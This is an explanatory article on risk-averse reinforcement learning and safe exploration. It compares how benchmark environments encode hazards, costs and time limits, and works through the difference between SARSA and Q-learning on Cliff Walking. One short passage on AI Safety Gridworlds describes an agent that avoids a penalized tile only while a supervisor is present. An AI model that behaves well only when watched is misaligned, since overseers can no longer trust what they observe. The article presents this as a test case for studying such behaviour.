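# Risk-averse and safe exploration in reinforcement learning benchmark environments

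## What it means for a learning agent to avoid risk

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns how to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring in more. This is a drawback for machines that can break things, because they can cause damage while learning. Two lines of research address this problem. Risk-averse reinforcement learning changes the objective, so that the agent gives up some average reward to make bad outcomes rarer or milder. Safe exploration aims to limit or prevent failures while the agent is still learning.

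Researchers often test risk-averse learning and safe exploration in small simulated environments that contain a hazard, a state the designers want the agent to avoid, such as a cliff edge, a hole in a frozen lake, a pool of lava or a collision. These environments take little compute to run and are easy to inspect. But "the agent avoids risk" can mean several things in them, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

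### States, rewards and values

Sutton and Barto (2018), in their widely used textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, split the problem into an agent, which learns and acts, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent receives the current state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and a new state. A Markov decision process formalizes this loop as a set of states, a set of actions, and a function p(s′, r | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ and reward r after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the designer has to define the state to include any earlier information that affects them. If a robot near a cliff can skid, for example, the state has to include its speed as well as its position.

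The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the odds of each action, in every state. An episode is one run from the start until the goal, a terminal failure or the time limit, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Designers often weight later rewards down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Discounting matters for safety tests because it reduces the weight of distant penalties as well as distant rewards. A penalty of −100 on the tenth step counts as about −39 at the start if the discount factor γ is 0.9, and about −91 if γ is 0.99.

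The value of a state under a policy π is the average return from that state onwards. Values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, which ties each state to the states that can follow it:

v(s) = sum over a of π(a|s) × sum over s′ and r of p(s′, r | s, a) × [r + γ v(s′)]

In words, a state is worth the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands.

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a yard, and there are three states in which it acts: the start, the road and the ledge. Moving from the start onto either route costs 1. On the road the robot arrives 99% of the time, for a reward of 10, and collides with a van 1% of the time, for −90. The ledge is quicker. The robot arrives 80% of the time, for 12, and falls 20% of the time, for −18. Arrival and accident both end the episode, after which there is nothing left to earn. With γ = 0.9 the values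 are:

- v(road) = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−90) = 9
- v(ledge) = 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × (−18) = 6
- start, then road: −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1
- start, then ledge: −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4

A policy that tosses a coin at the start has a value of 5.75, the average of the last two figures. The best policy takes the road and has a value of 7.1. The Bellman optimality equation identifies this policy by replacing the average over actions with a maximum.

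The value 7.1 does not show that one crossing in a hundred ends in a collision with a van. A penalty is added to the same sum as every other reward, so enough small gains can outweigh it. In an example from Sutton and Barto, a robot receives +1 for each empty can it collects and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. If searching on a low battery finds enough cans, the best policy is to keep searching, despite the occasional rescue.

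### Why learning needs exploration

The yard calculation used the true probabilities, which a learning agent does not have. The agent has to estimate values from the results of its actions, and it gets no data about actions it never takes.

Sutton and Barto show how much reward a learner can lose by not exploring. They used 2,000 random problems, each with ten actions. Each action's reward varies around its own fixed average, which the learner has to discover. A greedy learner, which always takes the action with the highest estimate so far, settled at a reward of about 1 per step, against a best possible of about 1.55. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first few tries of the best action had gone badly and it never went back to that action.

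The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one that looks best. The random pick can also land on the best-looking action, so with n actions that action has probability 1 − ε + ε/n and each of the others has probability ε/n. This is why the learner in the ten-action problems, with ε = 0.1, never chose the best action more than 91% of the time, however much it had learned.

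With ε = 0.1, once its estimates have settled, the robot in the yard takes the road in 95% of episodes and the ledge in 5%. Over 10,000 such episodes, it will have about 95 collisions on the road and about 100 falls from the ledge, so more than half of its accidents happen on the route it already rates as worse.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions". When epsilon-greedy explores, it is as likely to choose the step over the cliff as any other step. More sophisticated exploration is not necessarily safer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) points out that a strategy that follows one coherent plan over many steps could do more harm than random actions if the plan is bad.

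### Three questions that sound like one

Asking whether an agent avoids risk can mean asking whether its finished policy rarely reaches hazards, whether it gives up average return to avoid bad outcomes, or how many failures occurred while it was learning. The yard is enough to show how these questions differ. The comparison below uses three agents after exploration has ended, and "rarely" means in at most 2% of episodes.

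One agent ranks routes by average return. After training for 10,000 episodes with ε = 0.1, it takes the road, where accidents are rare. The agent is still risk-neutral, because it chose the road for its higher average return and would have chosen the ledge if the ledge's average return had been higher.

Another agent trains for just as long but ranks routes by the worst return it has received from each. After a single collision it prefers the ledge, because falling is much less harmful than being hit by a van. Its worst possible return improves from −82 to −17.2 while its average return drops from 7.1 to 4.4, which is pure risk aversion. It also falls off the ledge in one out of five crossings, both during and after training.

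The remaining agent ranks routes by average return and trains on six crossings, three by each route. There is roughly an even chance that all six go without an accident. If they do, every ledge crossing returns 12 and every road crossing returns 10, so the agent chooses the ledge.

| Agent | Accidents under the finished policy | Average return given up for protection | Accidents during learning |
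|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks by average, long training | 1% of episodes | None | About 195 in 10,000 episodes |
| Ranks by worst outcome, long training | 20% of episodes | 2.7 | About 1,905 in 10,000 episodes |
| Ranks by average, six crossings | 20% of episodes | None | 0 in 6 episodes |

Each agent does well in one column and badly in the other two. The two agents on the ledge also end up with the same policy, one through caution and the other through ignorance, so watching them cross would not show which is which.

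A test for risk aversion therefore needs an environment in which the safer choice costs something on average. García and Fernández reproduce a three-state example of this kind, which Heger published in 1994. One policy has an average return of 311 + 2γ and a worst case of 44 + 2γ. The other has 310 + 2γ in both respects. A risk-neutral agent picks the former for the sake of a single point, while an agent that looks only at the worst case gives up the point and gains 266 where it matters to it. (Ranking by the worst case is the extreme version. Milder objectives such as conditional value at risk, or CVaR, average over a chosen fraction of the worst episodes.)

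In many simple environments, an agent never has to choose between a higher average return and fewer accidents. Suppose every episode ends in success or an accident, all successes receive the same reward, all accidents receive the same penalty, and the time taken doesn't affect the return. Average return then rises exactly as the accident rate falls. A risk-neutral agent, which maximizes average return, therefore also minimizes accidents, so scores from that environment can't be used to tell whether an agent is risk-averse.

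*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) recommends reporting three numbers: how well the final policy does the task, whether it keeps within its safety limits, and the average harm over all of training. The paper counts harm in a signal separate from reward, as a constrained decision process does. These numbers alone do not show whether the agent traded average return for protection, which requires comparing its return with the best average available.

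### Where the danger comes from

An agent can reach a hazard because the environment is random, because its own actions are random, or because it does not yet know how the environment works. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls these aleatoric, algorithmic and epistemic uncertainty, and illustrates them with an agent learning an arcade game. In Tetris, uncertainty is aleatoric when it concerns the shape of the next piece, algorithmic when it concerns the exploratory moves that the learning program draws at random, and epistemic when it concerns the rules of the game, which the agent's designer did not know in advance.

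Benchmarks usually add environmental randomness through slip, which moves the agent in a direction it did not choose. A robot's skidding wheel is also environmental randomness, since Sutton and Barto count a robot's motors and linkages as part of its environment. More training does not make the ground less slippery, so the agent can only learn to walk where a slip does no harm.

Within an episode, an agent's random exploration has much the same effect as slip, the randomness in how the environment carries out an action. Sutton and Barto make the comparison exact by imagining an environment that, with probability ε, replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one. The best return possible in this environment equals the best return possible in the original for an agent that must keep exploring. Slip remains a risk after exploration stops, but the agent no longer takes random steps of its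 own. A policy that stayed well away from an edge because of those steps may then be needlessly cautious.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small grid in which an agent can impair its own behaviour. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a gold coin and can gain another 5 on the way by drinking whisky, which raises its exploration rate to 0.9 and makes it move mostly at random. Whether it learns to avoid the whisky depends on whether its value estimates account for these random moves, as they do in on-policy methods such as SARSA but not in off-policy methods such as Q-learning.

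Ignorance is different again, because data reduces it. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates this with a coin. More flips give a better estimate of the coin's bias, but the next flip stays just as random. The agent that trained on six crossings was ignorant in this sense. More crossings would have corrected its estimate of the ledge, but about one in five of those on the ledge would have ended in a fall.

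García and Fernández argue that an agent that learns only from its own experience has to visit a bad state before it can identify it as bad. Avoiding such states from the start therefore requires outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or a teacher. An agent with no prior information would have to rely largely on luck to pass a benchmark that allows no failures.

The sources of danger also call for opposite responses. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes how an optimistic agent seeks out the regions it knows least about to learn faster, while a pessimistic agent may avoid regions with variable outcomes to make its returns steadier. The ground beside a cliff can be both unfamiliar to the agent and variable in its outcomes.

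### Safe exploration as a research problem

Researchers were publishing on safe exploration before they agreed on how to define it. In 2008, Hans and colleagues called a transition fatal if its reward fell below a set threshold, and tried to explore without causing one. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) challenged the assumption of ergodicity, which the standard guarantees for exploration methods relied on. Ergodicity means that some policy can get the agent from any state to any other, so it can eventually recover from any mistake. This assumption fails when a mistake is irreversible, such as crashing a helicopter.

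Their alternative is to call a policy safe at level δ if, whenever the operator recalls the system, a return policy can bring it home with probability at least δ. This probability must account for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics. In one of their examples, a policy is safe under the average of two possible worlds but unsafe once the agent accounts for not knowing which world it is in. Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so their algorithm enforces a stricter but tractable condition, and may explore less than it safely could. It handled grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 cells.

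Ray and colleagues object that reversibility is the wrong test for many tasks because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. A more basic problem for benchmarks is that the simulator returns the agent to the start after every fall, so a fall has no consequences beyond what the designer chooses to penalize or count.

García and Fernández divide the field into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. They define safe reinforcement learning as covering "the learning and/or deployment processes", so work on either one qualifies. Leike and colleagues want constraints to hold during both normal operation and the initial learning period. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) uses a narrower definition, minimising the harm that arises from the learning process. The narrower definition is more useful to a tester because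 it counts failures during training even when the final policy is good.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought safe exploration to a wider audience in 2016 as one of several practical safety problems. The paper concedes that engineers can often avoid the problem by hard-coding safe behavior, such as a routine that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when the ways to fail are few and known beforehand, which may not be true of a system that runs a power grid. The paper proposes a suite of toy environments in which careless agents come to harm, but the harm follows enough of a pattern for a better agent to predict it. It also warns that agents can overfit to catastrophes that are too idiosyncratic.

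## Choosing a test environment: how each hazard is coded and what it can show

Two environments can look the same on screen but handle the same hazard differently. MiniGrid, a collection of small grid rooms, normally ends the episode with a reward of 0 when the agent steps into lava. MiniGrid also includes a wrapper (code that changes an environment's rules) called NoDeath. In a worked example in the Farama Foundation's *Action Bonus*, part of the MiniGrid documentation, NoDeath gives a reward of −1 for the same step and lets the episode continue. "The agent learned to avoid lava" means something different under each rule, so it helps to read the rules before running an experiment.

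### Six questions to ask of an environment

1. What reward does the hazard give? Some environments charge a large penalty, some give 0, and some leave the reward unchanged. Compare the figure with the reward for an ordinary step and for running out of time, because the agent responds only to the differences.
2. Does the hazard end the episode? Ending it cuts off all later rewards. That is a loss if they would have been positive and a relief if they would have been negative.
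3. Where is the randomness? Slip and wind can push a careful agent into a hazard, while a shuffled starting layout can't. If nothing is random after the start, a trained agent that has stopped exploring can walk along the very edge at no risk.
4. Does the time limit count as failure? Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's standard library of environments, has one flag for an episode that terminates and another for one that it truncates, as the Farama Foundation's *Env* explains. A tester who lumps them together may count a robot that stayed upright to the time limit as one that fell.
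5. Does the environment report a separate cost? In the code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, each step returns the cost as a value of its own, next to the reward. It is easier to miss in the driving simulator MetaDrive, where, according to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, it sits inside a dictionary of extra information.
6. Is doing nothing safe, and what does it earn? If an agent can idle safely, zero accidents is no achievement by itself.

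Most of these answers are in the documentation. Running an idle policy and a random policy for a few hundred episodes each is still worthwhile, because it catches misreadings and gives two baselines for the trained agent.

### The rules of nine common environments

The table lists answers to the six questions for the current version of each environment. The Gymnasium and MiniGrid rows draw on the Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking*, *Frozen Lake*, *Lava Gap*, *Crossing*, *Lunar Lander*, *Bipedal Walker* and *Walker2D* pages. The other rows draw on MASA's *Island Navigation*, which documents a recent port of that gridworld, Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, and *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which describes a suite of simulated robot tasks.

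| Environment and version | Reward for the hazard | Ends the episode? | Randomness | Is the time limit a failure? | Separate cost? | Is doing nothing safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking (CliffWalking-v1) | −100, against −1 for other steps | No, the agent returns to the start | None by default; slip optional | No limit listed | No | Yes, at −1 a step |
| Frozen Lake (FrozenLake-v1) | 0 | Yes | Slip on by default | Yes: 0, the same as a hole | No | Yes: always choosing "up" keeps to the top row, which has no holes |
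| MiniGrid lava rooms (LavaGap and LavaCrossing, v0) | 0 | Yes | None in the moves; a wrapper adds it | Yes: 0, the same as lava | No | Yes, for a return of 0 |
| Lunar Lander (LunarLander-v3) | −100 | Yes | Random push at the start; wind optional | No penalty at 1,000 steps | No | No, the craft falls |
| Bipedal Walker (BipedalWalker-v3) | −100 | Yes | Terrain | No penalty at 1,600 steps (2,000 in the hardcore version) | No | Only if the robot keeps its balance |
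| Walking robots (Walker2d-v5, Hopper-v5) | No penalty | Yes | Starting state | No: lasting 1,000 steps means the robot never fell | No | Only if the robot keeps its balance |
| Island navigation (MASA port) | −50 | Yes | None | In effect: −1 for each of 300 steps | Yes, 1 for entering water | Yes, for a return of −300 |
| Safety-Gymnasium Goal (levels 1 and 2, v0) | No change | No | Layout | No | Yes | Yes, outside a hazard |
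| CRAX (2026) | No change | Hazards don't; falls do for most robots | Layout in several tasks | No | Yes | Depends on the robot |

The number at the end of an environment's name is its version, but it doesn't change with every revision. Cliff Walking gained its slip option in v1, but Frozen Lake gained an adjustable reward schedule and slip rate without a new number. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* date that change to Gymnasium 1.2.1, in September 2025, while the Frozen Lake page dates it to 1.3. Names also differ between libraries. EnvPool's *Toy Text* lists slippery Cliff Walking as a separate environment and keeps the name CliffWalking-v0 as an alias for the v1 task without slip. A test report should therefore give the library, its version and every non-default setting, as well as the environment's name.

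A Lunar Lander score can obscure what happened in an episode. The agent steers a craft towards a landing pad, and its reward rises as the craft gets closer and slower and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points and each frame of the main engine subtracts 0.3, so about 333 frames of thrust subtract as much as the 100-point penalty for a crash. In the current documentation, the final −100 or +100 replaces the last step's reward, whereas an earlier text of the *Lunar Lander* page, also for v3, described it as an additional reward. The replacement rule makes failures easy to count, because the last reward of a failed episode is exactly −100. But leaving the edge of the view also gives −100, so counting only crashes requires checking the craft's horizontal position. The craft also earns its +100 for coming to rest on or off the pad.

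In Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot earns just over 300 points for crossing the whole terrain, minus a small penalty for using its motors. It counts as fallen when its hull touches the ground. A robot that falls just before the far end still finishes with roughly 200 points, far more than one that stands safely at the start for the whole episode.

Walker2d and Hopper have no penalty for falling. Walker2d gives a bonus of 1 for every step in which the robot is "healthy", meaning that its torso is between 0.8 and 2.0 meters high and tilts by less than 1 radian, so leaping too high also counts as a fall. A fall ends the episode, and the robot loses the reward it would have collected in the remaining steps. This loss shrinks as the episode goes on: in a 1,000-step episode, a fall at step 100 loses 900 points of bonus, and one at step 990 loses 10.

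Results for these robots don't carry over well between versions. Up to v4, Walker2d also received the bonus on the unhealthy step, and its right foot had about half the friction of its left. Both were fixed in v5. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* also says that the standard robot models date from around 2012 and are "not realistic relative to actual robot systems".

MiniGrid's lava rooms are simpler. In Lava Gap the agent has to get through a narrow opening in a strip of lava, and in Lava Crossing it has to cross one or more streams. The reward for success is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit), which is at least 0.1, while lava and a timeout both give 0. Simple Crossing replaces Lava Crossing's lava with walls, which makes it a useful control. If an agent fails there too, its trouble is finding the way, and its failures in the lava version are little evidence of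 how it handles danger. The NoDeath wrapper needs some care because it adds its penalty to any the environment already gives. In a MiniGrid room with moving obstacles, where a collision already gives a reward of −1, the wrapper's default setting makes it −2.

Leike and colleagues designed island navigation so that the agent, a robot, observes its distance to the nearest water. Entering the water breaks the robot and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts at most 100 steps. The software index ecosyste.ms lists the original code as archived, with its last change in May 2022, so a tester today may well use a port that has different rules. In MASA's port, an agent that waits until the 300-step limit scores −300, while one that walks into the water on its fifth step scores −54.

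Safety-Gymnasium (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the successor to Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019. In its Goal task, a robot drives to one target after another. It earns reward in proportion to how much closer it gets on each step, plus a bonus on arrival. Hazards are areas of the floor that the robot can drive through, which adds cost but doesn't reduce reward. Level 0 has no hazards and no costs, so every agent gets a perfect safety score. Level 1 has eight hazards and one vase, but the agent can knock the vase about without adding cost. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and there the vases do count toward cost. Elsewhere, the suite includes pillars that add cost on contact, moving objects called gremlins, and speed limits.

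CRAX adapts several of these tasks to run on graphics processors. Its tasks assign a cost for touching or entering hazards, speeding, standing too tall, touching the ground with a forbidden foot or leaving a permitted area. Some costs are all-or-nothing, and others grow with the size of the breach, so clipping the edge of a hazard incurs a lower cost than driving through the middle. Tomilin and colleagues made the inherited tasks harder and warn that navigation scores can't be compared with published Safety-Gymnasium results.

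Total cost alone can also be misleading in CRAX, because for most of its robots a fall ends the episode and no more cost can build up. If each step over the speed limit costs 1, a robot that falls within 24 steps will stay below the default limit of 25. Only the Pathway task adds a cost for the fall itself, so in the other tasks a low total cost means little without the episode length.

### A penalty inside the reward or a cost beside it

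The environments in the table differ most in how they record harm. A penalty is added to the reward, while a cost is recorded separately and usually has a limit on its total. Cliff Walking, Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker use penalties, Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX use costs, and MASA's island navigation uses both. Frozen Lake, the lava rooms and the walking robots use neither by default, so an agent that fails only loses the reward it could have earned.

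Where there is a separate cost, the usual formal problem is a constrained Markov decision process. Ji and colleagues write it as follows, with J^R for a policy's average total reward, J^C for its average total cost and b for the limit:

maximize J^R(π) subject to J^C(π) ≤ b

An environment can have several costs, each with its own limit. The reward and cost totals usually discount later steps, although Tomilin and colleagues report undiscounted totals when they test a finished policy.

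A penalty gives every episode a single score, which most tests of risk aversion need. The tester can compare the average score with the average over the worst 5% of episodes to see whether the agent accepted a lower overall average to do better in its worst episodes. The score doesn't show how many accidents happened, so a tester who needs that count has to log them separately. In Cliff Walking, for example, a return of −113 can come from one fall followed by the shortest route, or from 113 steps of wandering without a fall.

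The size of a penalty also determines how much task reward can make up for an accident. Tomilin and colleagues object that this leaves the designer to balance performance against safety by hand, and prefer an explicit limit. Their objection is fair where a real limit exists, such as a speed limit. But someone still has to decide what counts as one unit of cost and how many units are acceptable. CRAX applies the same default limit of 25 to steps spent speeding and to the depth of a robot's foot in a hazard, which are probably not equally bad.

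A cost measures harm in its own units, separately from reward, so an agent that learns only from reward has no reason to avoid a Safety-Gymnasium hazard. Making the agent risk-averse doesn't help, because driving through the hazard leaves its worst returns unchanged. A high cost for such an agent shows only that it wasn't trained on the cost.

The limit also usually applies to the average cost per episode. A policy with zero cost in nine episodes and a cost of 240 in the tenth averages 24, so it passes a limit of 25 even though one episode in ten reaches nearly ten times the limit. For rare but serious harm, the tester needs the whole distribution of costs. The limit may also make no difference. In two CRAX tasks at the easiest level, Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, even an agent that ignored cost finished within it. It is worth training one such agent first to check whether it exceeds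 the limit.

The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander* separates crashes from fuel use but not from landings. It splits the Lunar Lander reward into four numbers: one for crashing or landing, one for the shaping reward, and one for each of the two types of fuel use. An average of 0 on the crash-or-land number could mean that half the episodes ended in a landing and half in a crash, or that the craft stayed in the air until time ran out in every episode.

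A tester can also convert one type into the other, by subtracting the cost from the reward or by counting crashes as a cost, but this changes the problem the agent has to solve. An agent that learns from reward minus cost trades one off against the other, and as Tomilin and colleagues note, this doesn't guarantee that the cost stays within the limit.

### The hidden performance function

*AI Safety Gridworlds* adds another kind of score, a performance function that the agent never sees. It measures how well the agent does what the designers want, including acting safely. Each environment also has an ordinary reward function, whose rewards the agent observes. Leike and colleagues call an environment a robustness problem if the two functions are identical and a specification problem if they differ.

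In one specification problem, the agent can reach its goal sooner by pushing a box into a spot it can't be moved back from. The reward doesn't depend on the box, but the performance function deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. In another problem, the reward function deducts 30 points for stepping on a certain tile, but only when a supervisor is present, and the agent can tell whether one is. The performance function deducts the 30 points either way, so it penalizes an agent that avoids the tile only under supervision.

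Leike and colleagues address the objection that it is unfair to judge an agent by a score it can't observe. They reply that real designers often leave things out of the reward, and that some algorithms can still find the right behavior. They concede that each performance function fits only its own environment. A good score in the box environment is therefore no evidence that an agent avoids side effects in general.

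The performance function measures the task and safety together. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing, and is therefore safe in these environments, may score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. In the box environment, the general rules subtract 1 point per step, add 50 for reaching the goal and stop the episode after 100 steps. An agent that traps the box in a corner and reaches the goal in ten steps scores 30, which is 50 for the goal minus 10 for the steps and 10 for the trapped box. An agent that stands still scores −100, though it harms nothing. Leike and colleagues defend this design because they treat the performance function as the true reward, which should value completing the task. Testers therefore can't use performance in place of a count of violations.

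Island navigation is a robustness problem. Its hidden performance score is the same as its reward, so the performance score adds no information about how often the agent entered the water.

### Matching the environment to the question

Most of these environments can show how often a trained policy reaches hazards, as long as the tester counts the hazards directly and also reports task success. In Frozen Lake and the lava rooms, the hazard episodes are those that terminate with a reward of 0 before the time limit. Timeouts need a separate column, because an agent that idles would otherwise look perfectly safe if timeouts count as safe episodes, or completely unsuccessful if they count as failures.

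Testing whether an agent will give up average return for safety is harder, because the environment must offer a safer choice that earns less on average. This requires randomness that the agent can't remove. Cliff Walking with slip and Lunar Lander with wind are reasonable candidates, though the tester should check that the chosen settings create this trade-off. Cliff Walking without slip won't work, because nothing can push a trained agent over the edge. Frozen Lake with its default rewards won't work either, because falling into a hole and running out of time earn the same reward.

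MiniGrid can work too, with the wrapper that replaces some of the agent's actions with random ones. Suppose the limit is 100 steps, and the agent can choose between a safe route of 40 steps and a route of 20 steps that passes close to lava. The safe route gives a reward of 0.64, and the short one gives 0.82 if the agent survives. Without discounting, a risk-neutral agent will take the short route unless its chance of ending in the lava is above about 22%. A risk-averse agent should switch to the safe route at a lower chance, which the tester can find by varying the danger.

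To avoid failures during learning, an agent needs some way to recognize a hazard before entering it. Island navigation provides the distance to water, and Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task provides simulated lidar readings of nearby hazards. Frozen Lake gives the agent only the number of its current cell, so without outside information about the map, it can find the holes only by falling in.

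## Cliff Walking worked through: why one learner takes the longer path

Cliff Walking is a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner, and the ten cells between them are the cliff. Under the Farama Foundation's default rules, each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent never slips in a direction it didn't choose, and the episode ends only when it reaches the goal.

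The agent has three direct routes. It can go up one row, walk along the edge of the cliff and come down at the far end, which takes 13 steps. It can also go up two rows and cross along the middle row, which takes 15 steps, or go up three and cross along the top row, which takes 17. If it makes no random moves, its return is −13, −15 or −17, respectively.

Sutton and Barto use this grid to compare two learning methods, SARSA and Q-learning. Both get the same rewards and explore in the same way, yet Q-learning settles on the path along the cliff edge and SARSA on a longer route through the upper part of the grid. The difference comes from a single term in the update rule that has nothing to do with caution, even though SARSA's route looks cautious.

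### Three update rules

Both methods keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action a in each state s. An estimate stands for the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then carries on. After each step, the agent has left state S by action A, received reward R and arrived in state S′. It then moves the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α × [target − Q(S, A)]

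The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Q-learning dates from 1989 and SARSA from 1994. Expected SARSA, a later variant, is a useful third case because it lies between them.

| Method | Target | Assumption about the next action |
|---|---|---|
| SARSA | R + γ Q(S′, A′) | The agent takes A′, the action it has just picked, random or not |
| Q-learning | R + γ × the largest Q(S′, a) | The agent takes the action that looks best |
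| Expected SARSA | R + γ × the average of Q(S′, a), weighted by the policy's odds | The agent takes each action as often as its policy does |

SARSA is named after the five items in its update: state, action, reward, state, action. It is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploration. Q-learning is off-policy because it learns the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Expected SARSA is on-policy if it weights the possible next actions by the agent's actual probabilities of choosing them. If it instead puts all the weight on the action with the highest estimated value, it becomes Q-learning.

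Suppose the agent is walking along the edge and moves right, to the cell above the fifth cell of the cliff. Suppose also that its table already holds the correct values for an agent that never moves at random. In the new cell, "right" is worth −7, because the goal is seven steps away. "Up" and "left" are worth −9 each, and "down" is worth −113, which is −100 for the fall and −13 for the 13 steps from the start to the goal.

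Without discounting, Q-learning's target is −1 − 7 = −8. With epsilon-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1, the agent takes "right" with probability 0.925 and each other action with probability 0.025. Expected SARSA's target is therefore −1 + 0.925 × (−7) + 0.025 × (−9 − 9 − 113) = −10.75. SARSA's target has the same average, but each individual target is −8, −10 or −114, depending on the agent's next action.

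So the on-policy methods assign this cell a value 2.75 points lower than Q-learning does, and nearly all of the gap comes from the 2.5% chance of stepping off the cliff. The gap is similar at each of the ten cells above the cliff. As updates pass these gaps back towards the start, the on-policy estimate for the path along the edge falls below the estimate for the detour.

### What the experiments found

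Sutton and Barto ran Q-learning and SARSA with ε fixed at 0.1. After an early period, Q-learning had learned the values of the best route, but it collected less reward per episode than SARSA because its random moves kept taking it over the edge. This result describes performance during learning, while the agent is still exploring.

The ranking reverses if exploration stops. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), which shows the same two policies at ε = 0.3, points out that researchers often train Q-learning agents with random moves and then evaluate them with ε = 0. In that test neither agent falls, and the Q-learning agent scores −13 by walking along the edge, while the SARSA agent scores −15 or −17. Readers therefore can't interpret a report that one method "did better on Cliff Walking" unless they know the exploration rate during the test.

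The step size matters too. *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa* (Van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues, 2009) compared all three methods at step sizes from 0.1 to 1, again with ε = 0.1. It measured the average return over the first 100 episodes (50,000 runs) and over 100,000 episodes (10 runs). Expected SARSA beat the other two methods at every step size.

SARSA did well in the long runs only at a step size of 0.1. At large step sizes its estimates diverged, and its average over 100,000 episodes was worse than its average over the first 100. The targets above suggest why. With a step size of 1, each new target replaces the old estimate, so one random step off the edge changes a good cell's value from about −8 to −114. Expected SARSA averages over the possible next actions instead of sampling one. In a world without slip, this removes the sampling randomness from its target,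 so it can safely use a step size of 1.

*Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (2026) also finds that the standard methods break down on this grid, but only at step sizes above about 1. Its runs were much shorter and used a different exploration rule. Its modified versions of both methods stay stable at step sizes up to 2. Anyone who sees SARSA fail at Cliff Walking should probably try a smaller step size before drawing conclusions about safety.

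Another surprise was that Q-learning got its best early results with a step size somewhat below 1, even though a step size of 1 should suit it in an environment without slip. Van Seijen and colleagues explain that Q-learning first finds routes that keep some distance from the cliff, then improves them until they run along the edge. The edge route is better for an agent that has stopped exploring but worse for one that is still exploring, so learning a little more slowly helps at first. A Q-learning agent stopped early may therefore look careful only because it hasn't finished learning.

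### The arithmetic of the detour

The figures below are estimates of how much reward agents lose by walking along the cliff edge while they keep exploring with ε = 0.1. They apply to agents whose policies have stopped changing.

On the edge route, the agent makes 11 moves from cells next to the cliff: one from the start, where the cliff is to the right, and ten from the cells above it. Each move has a 2.5% chance of taking the agent over the cliff. The chance of surviving all 11 is 0.975^11, or about 76%, so about one attempt in four ends in a fall.

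At that rate the agent falls about 0.32 times for each time it reaches the goal. Each fall lowers the return by 100 points plus one for each step already taken, about six on average. The expected return for an episode is then about −(13 + 0.32 × 106) = −47, and stray moves that don't end in a fall lower it by roughly another point, to near −48. A fuller calculation gives an average between about −46 and −52, depending on whether the agent, after a random step up, goes straight back down to the edge or carries on along the middle row. Q-learning assigns the two options equal value.

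| Route | Return without random moves | Chance of a fall per attempt, ε = 0.1 | Average return, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, 13 steps | −13 | About 24% | About −48 |
| Middle row, 15 steps | −15 | About 3% | About −21 |
| Top row, 17 steps | −17 | About 3% | About −22 |

Most of the remaining 3% comes from the first move, since every route begins next to the cliff. The middle and top rows are less than a point apart, which is small compared with the noise from falls, each of which subtracts 100 points, so a SARSA agent that ends up on the top row instead of the middle one may not have learned anything about danger.

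The detour stops being worthwhile when random moves become rare enough. For small ε, the learner has an ε/4 chance of falling from each of the ten cells above the cliff, and each fall loses about 106.5 points on average. To a first approximation, the expected loss from falls along the edge is 10 × (ε/4) × 106.5, or about 266ε points. The detour loses 2 points because it takes two extra steps. The two losses are equal when ε is 2/266, or about 0.0075.

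At ε = 0.1, the detour is clearly better. At ε = 0.005, an agent that has learned the correct on-policy values goes back to the edge to save two steps, even though it falls there about once in 70 attempts.

### Why the detour isn't risk aversion

SARSA ranks actions by average return, as Q-learning does. Its average includes the agent's random moves, which make the detour the better route, so taking it sacrifices no average return for safety. A risk-averse agent at ε = 0.005 might well take the two extra steps to avoid one fall in 70, whereas SARSA would not, on average return alone.

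SARSA's apparent caution disappears as its random moves do. Sutton and Barto note that if ε gradually shrinks, both methods end up on the path along the edge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) specifies that SARSA converges to the values of the exploring policy if ε is fixed, and to those of the best policy if exploration fades to nothing while the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

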